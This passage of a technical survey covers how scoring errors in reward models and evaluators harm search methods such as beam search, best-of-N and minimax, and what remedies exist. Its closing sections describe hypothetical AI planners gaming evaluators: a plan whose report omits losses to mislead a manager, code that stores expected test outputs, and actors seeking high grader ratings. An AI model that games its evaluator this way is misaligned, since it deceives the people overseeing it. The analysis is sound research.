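The calculation assumes that every surviving search faces the same 2% risk in every round. Suppose instead that half of all problems carry no risk and the other half carry 4% per round. The average risk in the first round is still 2%, but about 60% of searches now survive 40 rounds. Survival could be as high as 98% if all the mistakes fell on the same 2% of problems, or as low as 20% if every round ruined a different 2%. To estimate how many long searches survive, we therefore need to know how the mistakes cluster as well as the average risk per round.

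Scoring errors are likely to cluster to some extent. When a PRM scores step 4, its input still includes step 3, and if it missed an error there the first time, it will often miss it again. Clustering raises the average survival rate but makes starting over less useful. With an independent 2% risk in each round, one search survives 40 rounds 45% of the time, and at least one of three separate searches survives 83% of the time. In the example where half the problems carry all the risk, running three searches raises survival only from 60% to 74%.

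Persistent errors can also keep wrong prefixes in the beam. When a wrong prefix gets an inflated score and the error persists, its continuations get inflated scores too. If the errors were independent at each step, the prefix would tend to lose its advantage in the next round.

### A lower limit on failure

Joo and Klabjan prove a lower bound on the probability that a PRM-guided search drops its viable prefixes. They model each score as the prefix's true value plus a fixed, bounded bias and a normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ. The random errors are independent across candidates and drawn anew each round.

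They start with a search that keeps only one prefix. Suppose k of its candidates are viable and m are not. The search must fail if all the viable prefixes score below some cutoff and at least one non-viable prefix scores above it. Place the cutoff a distance λ above the highest score that any viable prefix would get without random error (λ can be negative). Then

P(failure) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^k × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^m].

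Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Γ is the largest lead that any viable prefix has over any non-viable one before random error. The first factor accounts for the viable prefixes staying below the cutoff, and the second accounts for a non-viable one getting above it. The inequality holds for every λ, so the λ that maximizes the right-hand side gives the tightest bound.

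For example, suppose that one of eight candidates is viable and leads each of the others by 2σ. With the best cutoff, the theorem gives a lower bound of 12% on the search's failure rate, while the exact rate under the same assumptions is 29%. The theorem can therefore show that a search is risky, but a low bound doesn't show that it is safe.

Extra candidates affect both factors. More viable candidates make it less likely that all of them fall below the cutoff, but more non-viable ones make a misleading outlier more likely. A second theorem assumes each candidate is viable with probability p, which adds a (1 − p)^N chance that none of the N candidates is viable. Joo and Klabjan conclude that increasing N may not solve the problem when p is small.

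But their theorem doesn't show that raising N does harm. If all viable prefixes have the same true value, all others have a lower one, and the PRM is unbiased, a larger N always makes the right choice more likely, as in the earlier example with equal noise. A larger N could do harm only if the PRM were biased or its scores were noisier on wrong steps.

To extend the result to a whole solution, Joo and Klabjan multiply over the steps. If δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the lower limits on failure at each step, then

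P(still viable after T steps) ≤ the average of (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)…(1 − δ_T),

where the average is over the ways the search could unfold. Repeating the eight-candidate example ten times gives a limit of 27% on survival, while the exact figure is about 3%.

According to the paper's abstract, non-viable prefixes become more likely to receive misleadingly high scores as the reasoning gets deeper. The theorems don't establish this, because they assume that the random error never grows with depth, so later selections need not be riskier than earlier ones. The chance that at least one selection has already gone wrong does grow with depth.

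A wider beam helps because a search that keeps w prefixes fails only if at least w non-viable prefixes outscore every viable one. Joo and Klabjan adjust the second factor to account for this. The exact results for the eight-candidate example, with one viable candidate in every round, are as follows:

| Prefixes kept out of eight | Failure in one round | Survives 10 rounds | Survives 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
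| 1 | 29% | 3% | almost never |
| 2 | 13% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 70% | 25% |

In practice, a viable prefix often has several viable continuations, which would improve these figures. But a wider beam helps less if all its prefixes continue the same overrated opening, because they then share the same error.

### How well real PRMs fit the assumptions

Some evidence supports the assumption that random error doesn't grow with depth. *ReARTeR* (2025) found that PRMs were less accurate on early steps than on late ones, as Cinquin and colleagues did. *PRM-BAS* (2025) reports that a PRM's training loss was highest on early steps, so its search starts with a wide beam and narrows it as the solution progresses.

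*PRMBench* (2025) measured how well PRMs recognise faulty steps at different positions. PRMs gradually improved as the faulty step came later, while proprietary language models acting as judges did about equally well at every position. Faulty steps in this test were most common at step five and became rarer after that, so the results provide little evidence about much later steps, such as the fortieth.

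The assumption that every candidate's score is equally noisy is less plausible. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that a single score doesn't show how uncertain the PRM is, and that the PRM's training labels are often estimated from a limited number of samples. If each label is the success rate of eight continuations, its standard error is 18 percentage points for a prefix that succeeds half the time, but only 3.5 points for one that succeeds 1% of the time. A PRM trained on such labels may well be more reliable for some prefixes than for others.

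The most doubtful assumption is that errors are independent. In their own experiments, Joo and Klabjan score a partial solution by averaging the scores of all its steps. At step 20, 19 of the 20 scores in the average come from earlier rounds, and candidates that continue the same prefix share all 19. Their errors therefore carry over between rounds and are correlated with one another. Joo and Klabjan accept that similar prefixes may share systematic errors and base their remedy on this possibility, but they don't measure how strongly the errors are shared.

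### Maximin search

Their remedy, maximin search, changes only how the search decides which prefixes to keep. Ordinary beam search keeps the set with the highest total score. Maximin search keeps the set with the highest value of

total score − B√(sum of K over all pairs in the set).

K measures the similarity of two prefixes, from near 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones. The sum counts each pair in both orders and each prefix paired with itself. The sum is 16 for four identical prefixes and 4 for four unrelated ones, so the penalties are 4B and 2B. With B = 0.1, the search would choose the unrelated set even if its total score were up to 0.2 lower.

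If the PRM makes similar errors on similar prefixes, and B limits the overall size of those errors, then the penalty is the largest total error the set could have, and the search chooses the set with the highest worst-case true value. In practice, the search calculates similarity from the PRM's internal representations of the text. The true errors are unknown, so it sets B by how much the PRM's scores vary within a solution, which Joo and Klabjan describe as a heuristic.

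They also prove that the new rule rejects a beam full of similar non-viable prefixes if a viable prefix of a different kind scores only slightly below the weakest of them. The beam chosen instead may still contain no viable prefix. The theorems about failure concern independent random errors, whereas the penalty protects against shared errors, so the first part of the paper doesn't directly explain why the new rule should work.

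The experiments used two small language models and a PRM with 1.5 billion parameters. At each step the search compared 16 or 64 candidates and kept a quarter of them. These are the accuracies on MATH-500.

| Language model | Budget | Best-of-N | PRM beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
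| Phi-3.5-mini | 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Maximin search did best in all four rows, though each figure has a standard error of about two points. Joo and Klabjan report that it was best in 14 of the 16 combinations of language model, budget and test, including four ties. The extra selection work added only about 0.3% to the running time with 16 candidates.

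They also report average relative gains of 17% to 35% over PRM beam search, but the published accuracies don't reproduce that range. For the four combinations of model and budget, the average relative gains are about 28%, 3%, 26% and 9%. The average gain over all 16 comparisons is about two percentage points. Most of the large relative gains come from competition tests with 30 problems, where the accuracies were very low. With Phi and 16 candidates, for instance, accuracy on one test rose from 4.4% to 8.9%, which is four more correct answers over three runs of 30 problems.

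Joo and Klabjan tested resistance to bad scores by adding independent random noise to the PRM's step scores on 100 problems. With a standard deviation of 1, PRM beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. With a standard deviation of 3, the losses were 16.9% and 5.4%. The paper gives beam search's accuracy without noise as both 76% and 71%. If each result comes from one run, the reported losses match whole numbers of problems only if beam search started with 71 correct answers and maximin search with 74.

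On that reading, the heaviest noise left beam search with 59 correct answers and maximin search with 70. The same language model achieves about 70 on all of MATH-500 without search, so the noise may have removed most of the benefit of maximin search without making it harmful. The test also used independent noise, so it didn't examine the shared errors the penalty is designed to address.

### When beam search provably works

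*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published a month after Joo and Klabjan's paper, gives a more optimistic result for a different kind of beam search. This search selects partial solutions by how likely the language model is to write them, and uses a reward model only to choose among the complete answers at the end. It extends partial solutions one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it samples N possible next tokens for each partial solution and uses their frequencies to estimate the language model's probabilities. It then keeps the b extended solutions with the highest estimated probability.

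The main condition is that the first t tokens of the correct solution must be at least e^(κt) times as likely as any other text of the same length, for some fixed κ above zero. With κ = 0.1, the first 40 tokens must be at least about 55 times as likely.

This is a very strong condition. If two prefixes differ only in their last token, the probabilities of their shared tokens cancel out, so the correct token must be e^(κt) times as likely as any alternative. A program that could read the model's exact probabilities would find the correct solution without any search, by always taking the most likely token. He and colleagues assume that the program can only draw samples, so their search mainly has to overcome sampling error. They also allow a weaker condition, in which a few wrong prefixes at each length may be more likely than the correct one, as long as the beam is wide enough to hold them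 too. In that case, even a program with exact probabilities could need a beam.

They show that, without such a condition, a search that keeps one prefix can drop the correct solution at least 75% of the time, no matter how many samples it draws.

Even when the condition holds, sampling error can push the correct solution out of the beam. Suppose the correct solution starts with two tokens that each have a 1% probability, so the pair has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The program draws 600 first tokens. An extremely rare token that turns up once gets an estimated probability of 1 in 600. If its next token has a probability of one half, the wrong pair scores 1 in 1,200 and outranks the correct one. When there are many such tokens, they fill the beam. This is the optimizer's curse again, with the language model's own probabilities as the scores.

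He and colleagues therefore discard tokens that appear too rarely in the sample. In their worst case, the number of samples ordinary beam search needs grows with the square of c, where 1/c is the lowest probability the model gives to any correct token. With the filter, it grows roughly in proportion to c. The worst case is artificial, since it requires a vocabulary of many millions of tokens. The ideal filter also depends on the probability of the correct token, which is unknown in practice, so the practical version discards any token that appears less than 30% as often as the most frequent one.

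For a solution of L tokens and a large enough N, the chance that the filtered search loses the correct solution is at most

L e^(−N/(2cL²)) + (2c/b) e^(−κ²N/(48c)).

The first term covers the risk that the filter discards a correct token, and the second covers the risk that the beam drops the correct prefix. Both shrink quickly as N increases, so the risk per step can become small enough for a long search to succeed. But the guarantee is far from practical settings. With c = 2 and 40 tokens, getting the first term below 5% takes about 43,000 samples per prefix at every token, while the experiment with a real language model used 12.

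### The error that more sampling leaves in place

The reward model adds a separate error when it makes the final choice. He and colleagues limit its contribution to the expected loss of reward to

e + 2√(Cr²),

where e is the reward model's error on the correct solution and r² is its average squared error on ordinary samples. C is the number of samples the language model would need, on average, to write the correct solution once. Neither a larger N nor a wider beam reduces this term.

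C appears because a low average error over ordinary samples can hide large errors on rare ones. If a solution turns up once in 100 samples, the reward model's squared error on it can be 100 times the average. Search makes such solutions much more common among the final candidates. C can also grow exponentially with length. If the model generating the solution gets each token right 80% of the time, C is about 9 after ten tokens and 7,500 after 40. In cases constructed by He and colleagues, a loss of this general size does occur, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on C.

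The limit is often too loose to be useful. In the hardest simulation, C is 100 and r² is 0.01, which makes the second part of the limit 2, although the reward can't fall by more than 1. Filtered beam search still had its largest advantage over the other methods there. But the simulation defined the correct answer as the most likely one, so it was bound to favor a search guided by likelihood.

They also tested a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on 500 multiplications of four-by-four matrices. With similar numbers of sampled tokens, best-of-N got 33.2% right, ordinary beam search 37.2% and filtered beam search 38.8%. The filter's advantage over ordinary beam search was only eight problems. Widening the beam from two prefixes to eight made a much bigger difference, raising the best filtered result to 55.0%, although the wider search generally used more samples. Matrix multiplication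 probably suits the method because there are few sensible ways to continue a correct calculation. A proof may have many next steps, and the one that works may not be the most likely.

The two papers are compatible because they study different kinds of error. Joo and Klabjan show that errors in a fixed process reward model (PRM), which remain however many samples are drawn, can ruin a long search. He et al. study errors in estimated probabilities, which shrink with more samples, and assume that the probabilities favour the correct solution. When that assumption fails badly enough, their search also drops the correct solution permanently. He et al. leave PRM-guided search to future work, so neither paper shows when a PRM is accurate enough for a long beam search to succeed.

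## Which changes to search or scoring reduce the damage?

A program can reduce the damage from a fixed evaluator's errors by changing how it uses the scores, although drawing more samples doesn't correct the errors themselves. It can combine the scores differently as it passes them up the tree, adjust them for reliability, or select less aggressively. For some problems, it can also replace the learned score with an exact check.

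### Combining scores differently

Minimax gives a move the score of a single leaf, regardless of how many other scores had to be right for that one to count. Suppose a move leaves the opponent ten replies, and the evaluator gives the program a 90% chance of winning after each. Minimax values the move at 90%. But the opponent needs only one good reply, and if the chances are independent, the probability that all ten replies leave the program winning is only 0.9^10, or about 35%. A move that leaves only one reply, after which the program has an 80% chance of winning, would be much better, but minimax ranks it lower.

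Pearl proposed multiplying the probabilities instead. At the opponent's moves, the program multiplies its chances of winning after each reply. At its own moves, it multiplies its chances of losing after each option and subtracts the result from 1. If every score is exactly 0 or 1, this product rule gives the same values as minimax, so the two can differ only when some scores fall between 0 and 1.

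Nau tested the rule on Pearl's board-splitting game, treating the share of favourable squares as the probability of a win. These are the shares of correct decisions with ten moves left.

| Search depth | Minimax | Product rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 65.8% | 67.6% |
| 6 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| 7 | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| 8 | 58.1% | 74.7% |

The product rule and minimax make the same choice at depth 1, so their figures differ there only because Nau calculated one column exactly and simulated the other. As depth increases from there, the product rule improves while minimax gets worse. In a related game where neighbouring positions have similar values and minimax works well, the two rules were within 1.3% of each other.

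The product rule had only a small advantage in actual play. Nau had the two rules play 3,200 games against each other at each depth, and the product rule never won more than 54.0% of them, or 54.9% with scores adjusted to be closer to true probabilities. He thought much of this advantage could be due to chance. But he calculated from the accuracy figures that the product rule should win 53.9% of games at depth six, and it won 54.0%, so the small advantage there is probably real. To benefit from an opponent's mistake, a player has to keep choosing correctly afterwards, and the product rule was clearly more accurate for only part of each game.

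In *Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009), the program still uses minimax but also tracks how likely each value is to be wrong. At every position, it keeps either the value from the search or the evaluator's direct score, whichever is less likely to be wrong.

In one example, the evaluator is wrong 10% of the time. The program can move to either of two positions, and the opponent has two replies in each. In the first position, the evaluator scores both replies as wins for the program, so the search predicts a win. That prediction is wrong if either score is wrong, which happens 19% of the time. The evaluator's direct score for the position also predicts a win and is wrong only 10% of the time, so the program keeps the direct score. In the second position, one reply looks like a win for the opponent and the other looks like a loss for the opponent, so the search predicts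 that the program will lose. That prediction is wrong only if the first score is wrong and the second is right, which happens 9% of the time, so the program keeps the search result.

The program therefore expects to win from the root, with a 9.1% chance of being wrong. Ordinary minimax would also predict a win, but with a 17.3% chance of being wrong. Scoring the root directly would be wrong only 10% of the time, so the method's main benefit in this example is that it keeps the search from doing harm.

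Zuckerman and colleagues also tested the method on the board-splitting game. With an evaluator that was wrong at random 20% of the time, it made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax at depth seven, although its accuracy dipped slightly between depths seven and nine. They attribute the dip to the program sometimes applying the wrong error formula, because it cannot determine which positions are really lost. They also took boards on which minimax is not pathological and gave a share of the squares new random values. With a more natural evaluator, the new method beat minimax only when that share reached about half. In a modified version of kalah, the method won more games than minimax at every depth tested, using an assumed error rate of 20% that they had chosen by trial and error.

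Both methods assume independent errors, and neither can use alpha-beta pruning, because they need the scores that pruning would skip. With 30 moves per position, a full four-ply search scores 810,000 positions. Under ideal conditions, alpha-beta can search seven plies by scoring about the same number. In a game like chess, where depth helps, losing those three plies would probably weaken play far more than the better rule would improve it.

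Monte Carlo tree search usually averages scores, which limits the influence of any single score. Suppose one branch has nine continuations scored 5 and one scored 9, while another has ten scored 6. Taking the maximum favours the first branch, while averaging favours the second. Averaging is better if the 9 is a mistake and worse if it is correct. Rémi Coulom, who introduced the method in a 2006 paper on computer Go, found that averages underestimated positions and maxima overestimated them, so he used a value in between. The average also moves closer to the best continuation's score as the search visits that continuation more often. But as the UCT experiments showed, averaging can hide the right move even when every score is correct.

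These rules all leave unchanged where the search stops. Quiescence search instead extends the search to positions that the evaluator can score more reliably.

### Adjusting scores for reliability

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to move each estimate toward what one would have expected before seeing it, and to move the noisier estimates further. If true quality and scoring errors are both normally distributed, the adjusted estimate is

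m + (score − m) × v/(v + s²),

where m is the average quality of the options, v is the variance of their quality and s is the standard deviation of the scoring error.

Suppose quality averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2, so v is 4. Candidate A scores 9 and candidate B scores 8, with error standard deviations of 3 and 1. The adjustment keeps 4/13 of A's lead over the average, which lowers its estimate to 6.2. It keeps 4/5 of B's lead, for an estimate of 7.4, so B is the better choice despite its lower score.

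The adjustment can change the program's choice only if the program has information about which scores are noisier than others. Hallak and colleagues use the same logic to penalize unfamiliar Atari actions, estimating the noise from the search itself. A reward model that returns a single number doesn't provide this information.

Sometimes the score itself indicates how reliable it is. In the earlier example where wrong drafts had noisier scores, the chance that a draft was correct peaked at 37% for a score of about 1.3 and fell at higher scores. With 1,000 drafts, a program that picked the one scoring closest to 1.3 would be right 37% of the time, while a program that picked the highest-scoring draft would almost never be right. But to find the peak, someone has to check a large sample of scored answers, including enough high-scoring ones to detect the decline.

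Another way to estimate reliability is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. The program can subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average score, or use the lowest score. If three models give one answer 9, 9 and 3 and another 6, 6.5 and 7, the program would choose the first answer by average score but the second by lowest score.

This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. A persuasive wrong answer that gets 8, 8.5 and 9 wins under either rule. Averaging is limited in the same way. If any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the typical error by 23%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 29%. Iyengar's finding that many wrong answers fooled most of eight judges suggests that errors can be substantially correlated.

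Coste and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles of reward models help mitigate overoptimization. They used a larger reward model as the judge, the design that Gao's group had introduced. That same year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", because every member sometimes made the same kind of error. Scoring with an ensemble of five also takes about five times as much compute, which matters more in a search that scores every step than in best-of-N. Maximin search, which penalizes similar partial solutions, needs only one PRM.

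### Selecting less aggressively

A program can also avoid relying on the very highest scores. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of options, such as the best-scoring 10% of answers.

Choosing at random from the top-scoring answers can limit the damage even when nobody knows where the evaluator is wrong. Picking from the top 10% makes any particular answer at most ten times as likely as it would be in an ordinary sample, so the average harm is at most ten times as high. In general, picking from the top fraction q multiplies the average harm by at most 1/q. If one ordinary answer in 10,000 is disastrous, picking from the top 1% produces a disaster at most 1% of the time, even if the evaluator gives every disastrous answer a perfect score.

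Best-of-N has a similar limit of N times the ordinary harm, but this limit rises with every extra sample. A quantilizer can use more samples to locate the top 10% more precisely without changing its limit.

However, it makes less use of a good evaluator. The table applies the rule to the two examples in which one draft in five is correct, assuming unlimited drafts.

| Share kept | Correct, equal noise | Correct, noisier scores on wrong drafts |
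|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 32% | 30% |
| Top 33% | 38% | 29% |
| Top 10% | 55% | 14% |
| Top 1% | 77% | 0.5% |

A program can't safely get 77% without knowing which column describes its situation. In the right-hand column, a random choice from the top options can also be almost always wrong if the program keeps too small a share of them.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) analyses a rule of the same form, which samples N answers and picks at random from the top N/M. The paper measures success by the win rate, which is how often the chosen answer would beat an ordinary one in a direct comparison. With a perfect reward model and many samples, picking from the top tenth would win 95% of the time, because the average answer in that group is at the 95th percentile.

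They measure the reward model's error by how often it puts two ordinary answers in the wrong order. Their upper bound on the damage from such errors grows in proportion to N for best-of-N, apart from a logarithmic factor, but only in proportion to M for the new rule, so the new rule's guarantee doesn't get worse as N increases. They describe this as provably eliminating reward hacking, which is too strong if it suggests that the rule is safe at any setting, since M still has to suit the reward model.

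They also prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches any method at achieving a high win rate, apart from the same kind of logarithmic factor. They expect it to remain the usual choice when people don't need to raise N freely.

### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N favours high-scoring answers but doesn't always choose the highest. In the version used by Khalaf and colleagues, the chance of choosing an answer with score r is proportional to e^(λr). For three answers that score 1, 2 and 3, the chances are 9%, 24% and 67% when λ = 1. When λ = 3, the highest-scoring answer is chosen 95% of the time. A λ of zero makes all answers equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N.

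*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) explains that, at a fixed softness, sampling more answers brings the result closer to a fixed distribution that favors high-scoring answers exponentially according to their score. Unlike in best-of-N, more sampling therefore doesn't keep strengthening the selection.

Khalaf and colleagues show how to find the best λ. Raising λ helps as long as higher-scoring answers still tend to be better among those selected at the current λ. At the best λ, the proxy score (converted to a percentile) and true quality are uncorrelated among the selected answers. In their artificial test, where true quality fell as the score rose among the top 5% of answers, the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once there were around 50 answers. With trained reward models, the best λ reached the peak true score without the decline that followed under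 best-of-N.

That test compares a well-tuned method with one run past its best setting. Ordinary best-of-N also avoids the decline if it stops at the right N, and it then needs fewer samples. Choosing either N or λ this way requires true quality scores for a calibration set. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge this requirement as a main limitation, and suggest getting the scores from a language model judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute to use all the time.

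They also propose drawing the number of answers at random from a Poisson distribution and keeping the best answer. This gives nearly the same trade-off as the exponential weights, with only one setting to choose.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a related method that adds the language model's log-probability for an answer to the answer's reward. An unusual answer then needs a higher reward to be chosen. This should help if the reward model is least reliable on unusual answers, but it also favours mistakes that the language model makes often. The perplexity scores that Dalal's group tested probably have the same weakness.

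### Inference-time pessimism

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove how badly best-of-N can do and propose a method with a better guarantee. They measure the reward model's error by ε², its average squared error on ordinary answers. Because best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely, the average squared error on the answers it selects is at most Nε². The average error is then at most √(Nε²), a bound that grows with N.

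A simple case shows that this much damage is possible. Suppose one in 1,000 of a language model's answers is worthless but gets the highest score, while the rest are good and scored correctly. The reward model's ε² is then only about 0.001. But if we draw 1,000 samples, there is a 63% chance that at least one is worthless and therefore that we choose a worthless answer.

Sampling too few answers also does harm, because the program may not find a good one. Let C be roughly the number of samples the language model needs to produce an answer as good as the one we hope for. Huang and colleagues show that, with the best choice of N, the loss is at most about the cube root of Cε², ignoring constants, logarithms and the scale of the rewards. They also show that no method can guarantee a loss below about the square root of Cε². With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the upper limit is about 0.10 and the lower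 limit about 0.03. They construct cases in which best-of-N cannot reach the lower limit at any N.

Their method, inference-time pessimism, gives each answer a weight of

max(0, (score − cutoff)/β),

and sets the cutoff so that the weights average 1. Suppose the scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are equally common and β is 0.2. The cutoff is then 0.35, and the weights are 0, 0.75 and 2.25. The program never chooses the lowest-scoring answers and chooses the highest-scoring ones 75% of the time. With β = 1, the chances are 23%, 33% and 43%, much closer to a random pick. To make the choice, the program goes through its samples and accepts each one with a probability proportional to its weight, stopping at the first it accepts.

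These weights grow linearly with the score, so they stay much smaller than exponential weights. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no weight is above about 11. Under the same conditions, exponential weights can differ by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and the program might need a similar number of samples to apply them accurately.

With the right β, the loss is within a constant factor of √(Cε²), the best any method can guarantee. More sampling cannot push the loss above this bound, although accuracy can still fall if it starts out better than the bound. The right β depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown, so practitioners have to tune it.

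The experiments used 20,000 answers to each question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy for one small language model, Phi-3-Mini, compared with taking an ordinary answer.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
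| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-N did worse than no selection. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. Changing the reward model mattered much more than changing the selection rule, especially on MATH.

The comparison also favoured pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each test but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. According to Sriraman and Block, the latter of whom worked on both papers, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better in these experiments, with either higher accuracy or fewer samples. Huang and colleagues' own theory predicts little difference on these tests, since best-of-N is already close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong.

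The two papers reach different conclusions about best-of-N partly because they use different measures. A win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as one loss each. That may be reasonable for choosing between chat responses, where preferences often differ only slightly. Average reward is more suitable when a rare answer can be far better or far worse than the rest.

The table compares these methods on the example where wrong drafts get noisier scores, with unlimited drafts and each method at its best setting.

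| Method | Best setting | Chosen draft correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random draft | none | 20% |
| Soft best-of-N | λ = 1/3 | 23% |
| Inference-time pessimism | β ≈ 1.5 | 26% |
| Quantilizer | top half | 30% |
| Adjusting for reliability | score closest to 1.3 | 37% |

All of these methods avoid the collapse of ordinary best-of-N, whose success rate falls toward zero as N grows. But best-of-3 already succeeds 27% of the time. Weaker selection recovers little of the information in the scores about which drafts are correct, whereas the last method uses knowledge of how the evaluator goes wrong.

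### Replacing the learned score

If a program can check answers exactly, it doesn't need to select cautiously. Suppose a language model writes a correct proof once in 100 attempts. With a checker that accepts every correct proof and rejects every wrong one, the program succeeds 63% of the time with 100 attempts and over 99% with 500. The pass/fail verifier described earlier, which accepted 10% of wrong drafts, limited the same model to a success rate of 8%.

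Proof checkers come close to this ideal for mathematics written in a formal language. They verify that each step follows from the rules, but they don't check whether the formal statement matches the intended question. If a translation error makes the assumptions contradict each other, any statement can be proved from them. The search may then quickly find a valid but useless proof, and a better search would find it even sooner.

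Running code against tests checks only part of its behavior. A program that stores the expected outputs for the tested inputs would pass. Tests may also miss security flaws or code that is too slow on large inputs. Comparing a final answer with a key can accept a solution that reaches the right number through invalid reasoning, and it doesn't work for new problems, which have no key.

A program can use a learned score to decide where to search and an exact check to decide which answers to accept. Errors in the score then cannot make the program accept an answer that fails the check. They can still waste computation or make the program discard every partial answer that could have led to a correct one, so the failures that Yu, Li and Wang found in step-level search remain possible.

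### Comparisons at equal compute

Nau, Wilson's group and Zuckerman's group compared their back-up rules with minimax at equal depth, so their tests don't show whether the new rules would win with equal computing time, when minimax could use alpha-beta pruning to search deeper. Wilson's group expected its method to be at a serious disadvantage in games without pathology.

Huang and colleagues gave both methods the same maximum number of samples, and Khalaf and colleagues compared soft best-of-N with best-of-N on the same number of answers. Both comparisons used similar computation per question, but only the new method in each had a setting tuned for that number of samples. Maximin search and the Atari correction add almost no computation to the searches they modify, so their tests used nearly equal computation, although Hallak's group also tuned its penalty.

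Counting only sampled answers understates the compute an ensemble uses, because each of its models scores every answer. Five small reward models should be compared with one larger model that takes as much compute to run as all five, since Gao's group found that larger reward models can allow stronger selection before it does damage.

Tuning requires someone to supply true quality scores for the calibration answers. Those scores may well be more useful for training a better reward model, given how much the choice of reward model mattered in Huang and colleagues' results.

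## Is this a loss of accuracy or an alignment problem?

If an evaluator errs at random and a wide search picks a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, the user just gets a worse answer. But suppose a program chooses among business plans, using an evaluator that predicts how a manager would rate each one, and the top-scoring plan includes a progress report that omits the losses. That plan scores well because it would mislead the manager. This is an alignment problem, meaning that the system pursues something other than what its designers intended, and a better search makes it worse.

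Some search methods find such a plan more reliably than others. Suppose a plan has five steps with ten options each, and one of the 100,000 combinations misleads the evaluator. A program that scores 1,000 random plans will find it about 1% of the time. If each misleading step raises the partial plan's score more than the other options do, a program that picks the best option at every step will find it every time, after scoring only 50 options. A planner that understood the evaluator might work out the plan directly.

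### Goodhart's law and its varieties

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In the regressional kind, the score is the true goal plus noise, so choosing high scores also selects for noise. The optimizer's curse is an example. In the earlier example with equal noise, comparing more drafts still kept improving the choice, and Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model implies that choosing high scores raises the expected value of the goal. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) therefore overstates the risk from this kind of error when it claims that optimizing a measure, "however weakly", makes missing the real target more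 likely. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind to correct, because Bayes' rule can adjust for the noise.

Extremal failures occur when high scores come from cases unlike those in which the score and the goal were correlated. Suppose an answer's true quality is x − 0.05x², where x is some feature of the answer, and the evaluator has learned only from answers with x between 0 and 2. In that range the second term never exceeds 0.2, so an evaluator that scores answers by x looks accurate. But true quality peaks at 5 when x is 10, falls to zero at 20 and reaches −15 at 30. *Embedded Agency* notes that such changes often come with little or no warning.

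In the causal kind, the score stops tracking the goal because something acts on the score directly. For example, a teacher who simply raises students' grades doesn't improve their learning. A program that only chooses among finished answers doesn't intervene in this way, but an agent that acts in the world can.

Adversarial failures involve another agent with different goals, such as the program that learned to trap KataGo. A reward can also create the adversary. In a well-known story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect the money.

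Random scoring errors are regressional. The misleading business plan could be any of the other kinds. It is extremal if the manager judges unusual reports badly, causal if the plan alters the records he relies on, and adversarial, like the case of the cobra breeders, if the planner has learned to seek high ratings. The distinction affects the remedy, because an adversary can respond to a correction by looking for a different error.

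*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) instead distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. It proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. The harm can occur without anyone exploiting the evaluator. In the example where wrong drafts had noisier scores, choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts was far worse than taking one at random, even though the scoring errors averaged zero. So a harmful result alone doesn't show that a system has an alignment problem.

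### Agents that aim for high grades

Some alignment researchers argue on these grounds against any design in which one part of an agent (the actor) proposes plans, another (the grader) scores them, and the agent's only aim is to find the plan with the highest score. Suppose the designers want shorter waiting times at a hospital, and the grader predicts how a panel of doctors would rate each plan. Even a perfectly trained actor would be searching for high ratings rather than shorter waits. Among all possible plans there are probably some bad ones that the panel would rate above any good one. The actor is searching for those plans, and a more capable actor is more likely to find them.

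The argument doesn't apply to every agent that scores its plans. Suppose an agent discovers that the panel overrates plans with long lists of references. An agent whose goal is high ratings will add references, but one whose goal is short waiting times will trust the ratings of those plans less, because it uses ratings only as evidence about waiting times.

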